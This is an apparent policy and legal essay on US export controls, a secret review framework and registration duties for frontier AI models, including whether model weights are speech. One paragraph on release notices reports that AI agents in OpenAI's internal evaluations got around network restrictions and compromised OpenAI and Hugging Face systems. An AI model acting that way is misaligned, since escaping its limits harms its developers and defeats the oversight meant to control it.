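In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list and exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, saying it would have stifled innovation. The 2025 rule was public, applied to every developer whose models met its terms, and controlled a file rather than a service, whereas the letter was private, applied to one company and covered even use of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's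 note, calls the extension to models and access unprecedented. When the government withdrew the earlier rule, it gave up the category that would have made a control on weights straightforward.

Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, adds that nobody could tell what standard the government was applying. Officials might restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new, in which case Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 is a good defence. Or they might restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models share it. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because nobody can withdraw an ability once it has spread. But that standard could cover nearly every frontier model, and an agency without deep technical knowledge may gradually adopt it because it is much easier to administer.

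### The problem of checking nationality

Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A user's internet address suggests which country the person is in but doesn't show their nationality, since a user in Chicago may be a Brazilian student. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to ask every user for a passport or residence papers and stop the service until it had checked them.

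Business customers would have been even harder to screen, because many connect their own software to a model, so requests come from a program rather than a person. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might commit a deemed export if a foreign employee or contractor could access the model through an internal tool, even indirectly. A U.S. bank that had built an assistant on Fable, for example, would have had to find out which of its staff, and perhaps which of its customers, were foreign.

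Even careful nationality checks let some foreigners through. If a hypothetical service had 40 million foreign users and its checks wrongly passed one in a thousand, it would serve 40,000 people without a licence, each a possible violation. For a company facing criminal penalties, closing the service is safer, at least for a few weeks.

Lutnick's letter was in force for only 18 days, but it gave companies a reason to collect nationality data permanently. A provider that knows its users' nationalities could comply with a similar letter without cutting off its American customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which foreign nationals could access any frontier model, in case the government restricted others. The 2024 cloud customer proposal would have forced providers to check Americans to find the foreigners among them. The letter created much the same pressure without a public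 rule, a comment period or any limit on how long companies keep the data.

Anthropic had already begun to require 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could study jailbreaks, and it admitted that the change hurt its relations with customers. Retained requests help a company trace misuse, but officials can also obtain them through proper legal process.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that inspectors can track by serial number. This is a strong objection to controls on copied files, but it is less convincing for hosted access, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint. Anthropic cut off access within hours. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later could not have recalled them.

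### How access returned

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, removing the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Quartz (2026) put the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick could change the list at any time and bring back the licence requirement.

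The list largely solved the nationality problem, since Anthropic needed to know only which organisation a user belonged to. But it did so by letting the government decide who could have the model, which goes well beyond a recipient report.

The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), credited the company with "significant progress" and said it had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product ends up with someone the seller did not intend.

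Anthropic made promises in exchange for the lifting of export controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* refers to a set of security commitments, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company would give designated government partners expanded early access to future models. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how widely they work, how easily they could be weaponized and how easy they are to discover. Officials and Anthropic had argued about these same points in June without such a scale.

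### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline in the June order. On 4 August it went through the document with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the framework. The White House did not plan to publish the document.

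Outsiders know about the framework only through unnamed people who were briefed on it. Nolan writes that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though one of her sources said it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. A mixture of officials, rather than one agency, reviews it for up to 30 days in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. During the review, the company apparently has to limit its own employees' access to the model. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which most of the laws on release do not.

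The thresholds and the names of the trusted partners remained secret. Even allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, though the evidence for this comes mainly from Nolan's reporting. Axios's sources said only that the meeting had discussed them. The exclusion would spare open developers a review that could delay them by a month, but some still disliked it because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although their developers probably would not have volunteered.

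Security is a reason to include open-weight models rather than exclude them, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The EU's AI Act treats early notice from developers of open models as especially important for much the same reason.

Smaller companies complained that a few large firms were shaping rules that would affect everyone. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September, asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had earlier called the framework a "rulebook" that could not work if only the companies knew its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the framework a "de facto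 licensing regime".

A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The official said of the secrecy, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". This answer is weak because the order classifies the test but not the framework, so officials could publish the procedure, the confidentiality rules and the method of choosing partners without revealing the test questions. Small developers need this information to decide whether to volunteer.

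CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House seems not to have released it by early December. The administration has publicly focused instead on a different arrangement, an accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, none of which concerns early access for the government. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

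### When a request becomes hard to refuse

Formally, a developer can ignore the framework without penalty. WilmerHale emphasises that the order requires no tests, gives the government no veto and leaves developers in control of when they release a model. The Anthropic affair makes this freedom look less secure. If Sacks's account is right, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, Anthropic refused, and the government then required a licence. Another developer that received such a request would have to consider what Commerce might do if it refused.

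OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The timing suggests that OpenAI acted out of fear but does not prove it. The company might have chosen a cautious release anyway, as Anthropic had with Mythos.

Pressure can also come through contracts. WilmerHale says terms like these "may well migrate into procurement standards", so that a company wanting to sell to the government, or to a bank the government regulates, would have to show that it had taken part. A developer with no such customers could still refuse to take part.

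Cryptographers in the early 1980s could decline the NSA's review of their papers. In June 2026, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse an official's request, because the same official had a separate power over its product and could use it immediately without giving reasons. The company would then lose its customers before anyone could review the decision.

American courts have occasionally treated official advice as a command. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was informal censorship and an unconstitutional prior restraint. A developer could rely on the case if officials backed a request for early access with threats, but it would have to show that releasing a model is speech.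 Without a threat, the framework would probably not be enough.

The letter may also have weakened companies' incentive to cooperate. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch and still lost the right to offer it freely three days after launch. A company might conclude that early access gives officials more to object to and gives the company no assurance in return. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect compliance with the voluntary framework. It also warned that attackers might target the sensitive model details that early access would place in federal systems.

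Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that this power should rest on a statute, with an open and fair procedure based on technical evidence. It objected to a letter that met none of these conditions. Its position is consistent, but it means the company would accept an approval requirement, which the free-speech plaintiffs of the 1990s fought.

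### No ruling from a court

The only known lawsuit challenging the letter came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reports. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the company's claim that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the company also argued that the models are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from control.

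The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so Legion could not simply argue that the decision was unreasonable. A plaintiff can still argue that an agency went beyond the Act or violated the Constitution, and Legion had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Whether hosted access is an export matters a great deal, because if it isn't, Commerce had no authority over Fable's users, however dangerous the jailbreak was.

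No court seems to have decided the case or reviewed the framework by early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which gives the government a good argument that the case is moot. Courts sometimes hear such a case anyway if officials could easily repeat what they did. Legion could point out that Commerce never conceded that it lacked the power to impose them and could send another letter at any time. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).

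## How far the objections apply to frontier model releases

Governments have demanded notices, copies and lists of names in very different circumstances, which largely explain how each demand ended.

| Case | Duty | When due | Who files | Who can read it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption code, from 2000 | Notice | At publication | Author | Two agencies | Dropped for standard encryption, 2021 |
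| Apple's 1999 licence | Notice | When changed code goes into use | Anyone who changed it | Apple and the public | Removed by Apple, 2001 |
| Books for the Library of Congress | Deposit | Within three months of publication | Copyright owner | The Library | Unconstitutional as enforced, 2023 |
| Pesticide research | Registration with data | Before sale | Manufacturer | Officials, partly the public | Mostly upheld, 1984 |
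| NAACP members | Member list | On demand | Association | State officials | Blocked, 1958 |
| Charity donors, California | Donor list | Yearly | Charity | State officials | Struck down, 2021 |
| Campaign donors | Donor list | Regularly | Candidate or committee | Public | Upheld, 1976 |
| Large cash transactions | Customer report | After the transaction | Bank | Officials | Upheld, 1974 |
| Commerce Department's AI reports | Notice, then questions | Quarterly, from before training | Developer | Officials | Never made permanent |
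| EU AI Act | Notice | Two weeks after the threshold is met or foreseen | Developer | Commission, with a public list to follow | In force |
| China's generative-AI filing | Filing that works like approval | Before launch | Service provider | Officials, with a public register | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration | Before developing or operating in the state | Large developer | Officials, with a public list of names | Starts January 2027 |

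The courts in these cases rejected demands for a copy with nothing in return, or for the names of people who had joined or supported a cause. None struck down a duty merely to give notice of a product.

### A named developer

Anonymity mattered most to individuals who could hide from the state and had reason to. Debian's dissident is an extreme example, and the door-to-door canvassers in *Watchtower* are a milder one. A company with more than $500 million in revenue is in neither position, since it has offices and tax records and advertises its models under its own name. Even the NAACP, which had far more to fear from Alabama than OpenAI has from New York, gave the state the names of its directors and officers.

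The objection is stronger for individuals inside the company. If New York's disclosure statement leaked, an engineer named in it as a contact or an owner could receive threats. Officials need to be able to reach someone at night, but a job title and a staffed telephone line would work nearly as well as a name.

In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) lists the right to speak anonymously among the constitutional problems with compulsory AI notices, labels and risk assessments, for both developers and deployers. Many deployers are individuals, so requiring everyone who publishes a model to identify themselves would raise the *Watchtower* problem again. The problem is mostly theoretical for the companies New York means to regulate, as long as the thresholds exclude individuals.

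### The people on a recipient list

In the donor and membership cases, a name on the list revealed what somebody believed. An account with a general chatbot reveals almost nothing about its holder's beliefs, because people of every opinion have one. A court might therefore see a list of ten million account holders as closer to a bank's customer records than to the NAACP's membership roll. A customer list reveals more about the people on it as the model becomes more specialised. If a developer sold a version adapted for asylum cases, a list of its customers would identify immigration lawyers and perhaps some of their clients.

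Officials' best reason for collecting names in advance is that a list saves time after an attack. This reason is weakest for the releases that worry them most, because a company that hosts a model can search its own records, and an attacker who used published weights probably got them without giving a name, so he would not be on any list.

A list does add information when a developer gives weights to selected partners, because officials might not otherwise know that a copy exists in a particular building or that a foreign company controls the firm holding it. The membership cases give these partners little help because they are businesses in a commercial relationship, but they could still object to having their plans exposed.

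### One model released in three ways

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and could release it in any of three ways. The figures in this example are invented.

Release notices are nearly the same each time, while recipient reports vary far more. Each notice gives the company's name and contact details, the model's name, the training compute, the release date, the form of release and the address of the safety report. It fits on one page and names no user or partner. For a public release, the company adds the address of the weights and could add their hash so that officials can identify exact copies later.

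| | Hosted service | Weights sent to partners | Weights posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10 million accounts | 20 companies | Anyone, including 5,000 people who fine-tune the model |
| What the company could report | Account names, emails and payment details | Company names, addresses, dates and versions | A web address and a count of downloads |
| Who would be exposed | Account holders | The partners and their commercial plans | Nobody, unless the host requires a login |
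| Where the report fails | Users behind business accounts and false names | Copies a partner passes on without saying so | The first copy that one downloader gives to another person |

For the hosted service, the list would be out of date as soon as the company sent it. If 4 percent of the ten million accounts open or close in a month, 400,000 entries would change before the next monthly report. The list would also leave out many of the model's users. Suppose 5,000 of the accounts belong to businesses that have built the model into their own products. The list would include those businesses but not the people who use their products, and the company could name those people only by making each business check its customers' identities. An official could also look up whether a particular journalist had an account, and a thief who broke into the register would get the contact details of all ten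 million customers.

A list of the 20 partners fits on one sheet and is correct on the day the company files it. The duty becomes more intrusive if the state also wants the names of the employees who can access the weights. At 100 employees per partner, that is 2,000 people, some of whom may be foreign nationals with good reason to worry about export law. The list becomes wrong when a partner gives a copy of the weights to a contractor, but the developer can require partners by contract to report such transfers. The encryption sales rules are more lenient about resellers, since they require the exporter to report only the end users whose names it has already collected.

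Full compliance is impossible with the public release. The hosting site might count 300,000 downloads, but one person may have downloaded the weights ten times, and one download may supply a whole university. If 3,000 of the 5,000 people who fine-tune the model on their own data publish the results under usernames, the developer and officials can both find those versions by searching the web. The developer has no way to find the other 2,000 people, who keep their versions to themselves. A login would identify at most the first downloader, and it would make people identify themselves before they could receive something, which the Supreme Court objected to in *Lamont*.

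A legislature could move the duty to the people who fine-tune models. That would produce 3,000 release notices if it covered only published versions, or 5,000 if it also covered private ones, mostly from individuals without lawyers. Every complaint that Debian's contributors made about notices would apply. Officials would receive thousands of forms about models that write better Portuguese or imitate a particular novelist, but would hear nothing from someone who had removed a model's safeguards to attack a hospital. For an open release, it makes more sense to let the developer list "the public" as the recipient.

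### Whether a notice deters publication

The permit requirement in *Watchtower* hindered people who decided on the spur of the moment to speak to their neighbours. Developers release frontier models only after months of training and testing, so a one-page registration form is unlikely to stop a release.

Developers have more reason to fear what officials might do with the notice. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that an official could restrict a model within days of its release, without a public rule. A company planning to post a model's weights might expect early notice to give officials time to send such a letter before the release. Giving notice only at release would remove this fear, but officials would then have no warning. Because posted weights cannot be recalled, a government that wants to prevent harm needs the information before release, when the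 developer has the most to lose from sharing it.

A release notice would also fail to cover some of the incidents that legislators now cite. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Because the agents were running inside the company, officials would have learned nothing from a duty triggered by release. These incidents are a reason to require summaries of risk from internal use, as New York and California do, but they do little to justify a list of the people who receive a released model.

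### Whether weights are speech

A developer who argues that a notice requirement burdens publication has a stronger constitutional claim if publishing model weights is speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or weights are speech.

The argument for protection starts from rulings that source code is speech. In a comment to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on those rulings to warn that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", according to an essay on the law and national security site Lawfare, which itself argues against a general right to distribute weights. Comparing weights to source code has some merit, because researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and build on them, and a written description of a model is a poor substitute. Bernstein's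 supporters made a similar argument about ciphers.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes a model's training algorithms from its weights. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with colleagues. People don't discuss trillions of weights individually, and the paper considers weights more like object code than source code because they determine how a machine responds to an input. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise describes weights as mainly functional and not a medium of human communication, and concludes that distributing them is conduct.

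The comparison with object code helps this side less than it appears to. The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence about how people use object code to communicate, though Mark and Scher read the decision as denying protection. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit treated both source and object code as protected when one programmer sends them to another, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

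Mark and Scher also point out that even specialists mostly do not understand how a model's internals work. This weakens the claim that weights express ideas. It is also why some researchers want copies to study, but wanting to study something does not make it speech. If it did, a biologist would have a free-speech right to receive any virus.

The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company sued and lost.

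The court rejected the idea that all code is speech. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets no First Amendment protection. The court disagreed with *Junger*'s comparison between code and a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use and cannot make anything happen on its own. It also thought that the ability to convey an idea was not enough for protection, since robbing a bank can teach people how to rob one.

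A judge deciding whether particular code is covered must now consider its technical nature, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company had not explained its files well enough for the court to apply this test and had declined an earlier invitation to add the missing facts, so the court never decided whether gun files are speech.

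Observers disagree about whether the ruling helps technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it improved their chances of protecting their code, because it confirmed that some code is covered. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a commentary in a Richmond law journal, describes it as a new test and a new obstacle. Bloomberg Law is probably right about companies with good evidence that people use their code to communicate, but a company that had hoped to rely on *Junger* alone is worse off.

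Under this test, the same file of weights could be speech in one setting and not in another. A university that publishes copies of a small model from many stages of training, so that other researchers can study how it learned, has a decent claim because the recipients examine the files as part of a scientific exchange. A company that posts a frontier model for businesses to run has a weaker claim, because most of its users never look at the weights. The Third Circuit compared functional code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they convey information. Weights that people download only to run seem closer to such tools than to an essay.

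The Supreme Court may yet change this. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and says that the Third Circuit has created a split among the appeals courts. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The justices asked it to do so on 24 September, and it filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case. A request for a response suggests some interest, but the Court still turns down most such petitions.

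Whether a model's answers are protected speech is a separate question. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many of them are. He notes that the first court to face the issue said it was "not prepared" to decide it at an early stage, and that the case then settled. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) harshly criticizes that court's doubts. Mark and Scher find the case for protection strongest when a person uses a model as a tool for their own speech.

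Even if a model's answers are speech, its weights are not necessarily speech, just as a newspaper's freedom does not make its printing press speech. But the government cannot treat the press like any other machine. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. Another essay on Lawfare, which favours strict scrutiny for rules aimed at language models, defines such a model as one trained on a corpus of speech. A developer could use these points to argue that a rule for language models alone singles out a tool for making speech. This argument would be much stronger against a ban than against a requirement to file a one-page notice.

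Whether model weights are speech may matter less for a notice requirement than either side supposes. If they are, courts that follow *Junger* and *Corley* will apply intermediate scrutiny, which a short notice with a clear safety purpose should survive. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit allowed the commission to require sellers of an automated trading program to register, and did not regard the program as speech in that setting. The ruling helps New York, but the comparison is imperfect because a model that writes essays does more than trigger trades.

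Two free-speech claims remain even if weights are not speech. People on a recipient list may have a right to associate in private. The filing also consists of words that the state requires a company to write, so courts would have to decide how strictly to review that requirement.

The law on this last point has become less predictable. According to a third Lawfare essay, judges may apply *Zauderer*, the lenient rule for factual disclosures, or *Central Hudson*, a stricter test under which the government must show that a rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to. The choice of test can decide whether a requirement survives. LawAI reports that the judge who refused to suspend California's training-data law applied a stricter test than *Zauderer* and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops. xAI's appeal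 is before the Ninth Circuit. A notice that gives a model's name and release date should pass either test, but each extra question about risk or training gives a challenger more to contest.

### From notice to approval

People who fear that notice will turn into approval can point to China, where a filing became a condition of launch without a new law, and to the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which would require officials to propose a licensing system within a year. Defenders of registration can reasonably point to the American encryption notice, which replaced a licensing system and which the government later mostly abolished. How officials use a notice depends largely on how dangerous they think the product is. In the 1990s they came to see encryption as ordinary commerce, but in 2026 their worries about frontier models were growing.

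The First Amendment may not prevent an approval requirement. Mark and Scher, who favour approval, expect courts to treat it as an administrative prior restraint and allow it if it has clear standards and the safeguards that *Freedman* required of film censors. They argue that a content-neutral rule may not need even those safeguards, but concede that many safety tests are not content-neutral. An official who checks whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is judging the content of its output, so the rule would probably face strict scrutiny.

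Some argue that a registration requirement could survive a First Amendment challenge. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, where the harm is easy to describe, and weaker for a model that might one day escape its developer's control.

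A ban on one particular publication is much harder to defend. The government must show that the publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher cite a rare case in which it succeeded. In 1979, a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A government that blocked one company's open weights would face the same difficulty if a rival abroad posted a comparable model the next week.

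If weights are not speech, none of these safeguards applies, and the Constitution does little to stop a notice requirement from becoming a licensing requirement. A legislature that wants only notice would have to write the limits into the statute, as the registry proposals do, and could require a new law before any approval step is added. Such drafting would not limit powers granted by other laws. In the case of the Anthropic letter, the Commerce Department acted under a separate export power that no registration law would have restrained.

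### Theft and misuse of the register

The harm from a leak like that of California's donor forms would depend on what a new AI office collects. A thief who stole New York's disclosure statements would get some addresses, some shareholders' names and about three telephone numbers for each company, most of which could be found elsewhere with some effort. If the register also held training methods, a single theft could give a competitor or a foreign government the work of several laboratories. If it included a full recipient report, the theft would also expose the private details of millions of customers.

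Supporters of a fuller register reply that governments guard far more dangerous secrets, and that some developers may have worse security than the agencies. They may well be right, but developers would still keep their own copies, so filing sensitive records with an agency would give attackers a second target. It is better to leave those records with the company and let officials inspect them there.

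Officials can also misuse a register without leaking it, for example to pick out companies they dislike. For frontier developers, a bare list adds little to this danger, because officials can already find them. The Commerce Department knew where to send its letter in June 2026 without a register. A list of customers would add more danger, because it could lead officials to people they would never otherwise have noticed.

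### Burden

The burden objection was strongest where small organisations faced one demand too large for their means, or many demands at once. Valancourt could not afford to send the government hundreds of books, and Debian feared that thousands of authors might each impose a small duty. Neither problem is serious for a frontier developer. Even the Commerce Department's quarterly reports, which required much more information than a notice, would have cost very little compared with a training run.

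Frontier developers have a stronger objection to the number of governments involved. The same release may require a public report under New York and California law and a notice to the European Commission, each with its own definitions and deadlines. The forms are cheap to complete, but lawyers have to check that they do not contradict each other. A shared form would solve most of this problem, and New York and California already accept the same release report.

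Having so few filers also helps the agency. Officials asked Debian to stop sending its many emails, but an office that receives a few dozen notices a year can read them all and call the companies with questions. So a notice duty could well be more useful for frontier models than it was for encryption.

### What the thresholds protect

Most of the replies above depend on thresholds that exempt individuals. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to change both the numbers and what they measure. This flexibility is sensible for tracking risk, but a threshold that officials can lower protects small developers less than one fixed by statute.

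At present, the cost of training protects individuals from having to register better than any legal drafting does. If 10^25 operations cost 30 million euros, a figure within the European Commission's 2024 estimate, a run of 10^26 would cost about 300 million. That would fall to one million after a little over 16 years if the price of an operation halves every two years, or after about eight if it halves every year. At that cost, a threshold based only on compute would cover university departments and well-funded volunteer groups.

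Better training methods have the opposite effect, since they let developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold. If legislators respond by lowering the threshold to 10^24, it will cover training runs that cost about 3 million euros at the 2024 prices above, which some universities and open-source groups could raise. Lowering a compute threshold to keep track of dangerous abilities will therefore eventually bring more small developers under it.

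New York's registration requirement has a revenue test, so it will not cover volunteer groups even as computing gets cheaper, because they do not earn $500 million. The EU's notice duty and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill have no such test. An agency could safely have the power to adjust the compute threshold, provided that only the legislature could lower the revenue threshold.

Fine-tuning is a more immediate risk. A student who adapts the model in the earlier example might use 10^20 operations, a millionth of New York's threshold. She is not a frontier developer if the law counts only her own computing, but if it also counts the original training, her version is a frontier model, and so are the other 4,999 people's versions. The revenue test would keep them off New York's register, but as small frontier developers they would still have to publish a report with each release and report serious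 incidents.

Counting only added compute would protect the student, but it would also let a well-equipped group download the same model, spend 5 × 10^25 operations making it much better at breaking into computers, and remain under the threshold. A legislature could close most of that gap with a separate, lower threshold for added compute, set well above anything an individual can afford. A group that only removed the model's safeguards could still fall below the lower threshold, since removing them may take very little compute.

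No threshold can restore control over published weights either. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each frontier laboratory to have an independent supervisor with the power to stop a release, but they admit that this fails for open models because "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". They suggest that open developers could still publish a record of their decisions and of how long they spent building and checking each model. They leave the open-model community to work out what independent challenge would look like.

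The objections hold for the period after release. Before release, an open frontier model usually has an identifiable company behind it, and a notice duty can reach that company while it still controls the only copies. Afterward, the developer can report where it put the weights and what it has since learned about them, but it cannot supervise anyone who runs them. If the developer is abroad and ignores the law, the government may be able to reach only the hosting sites and users. A government determined to enforce registration would then be tempted to regulate the individuals its thresholds were meant to protect.
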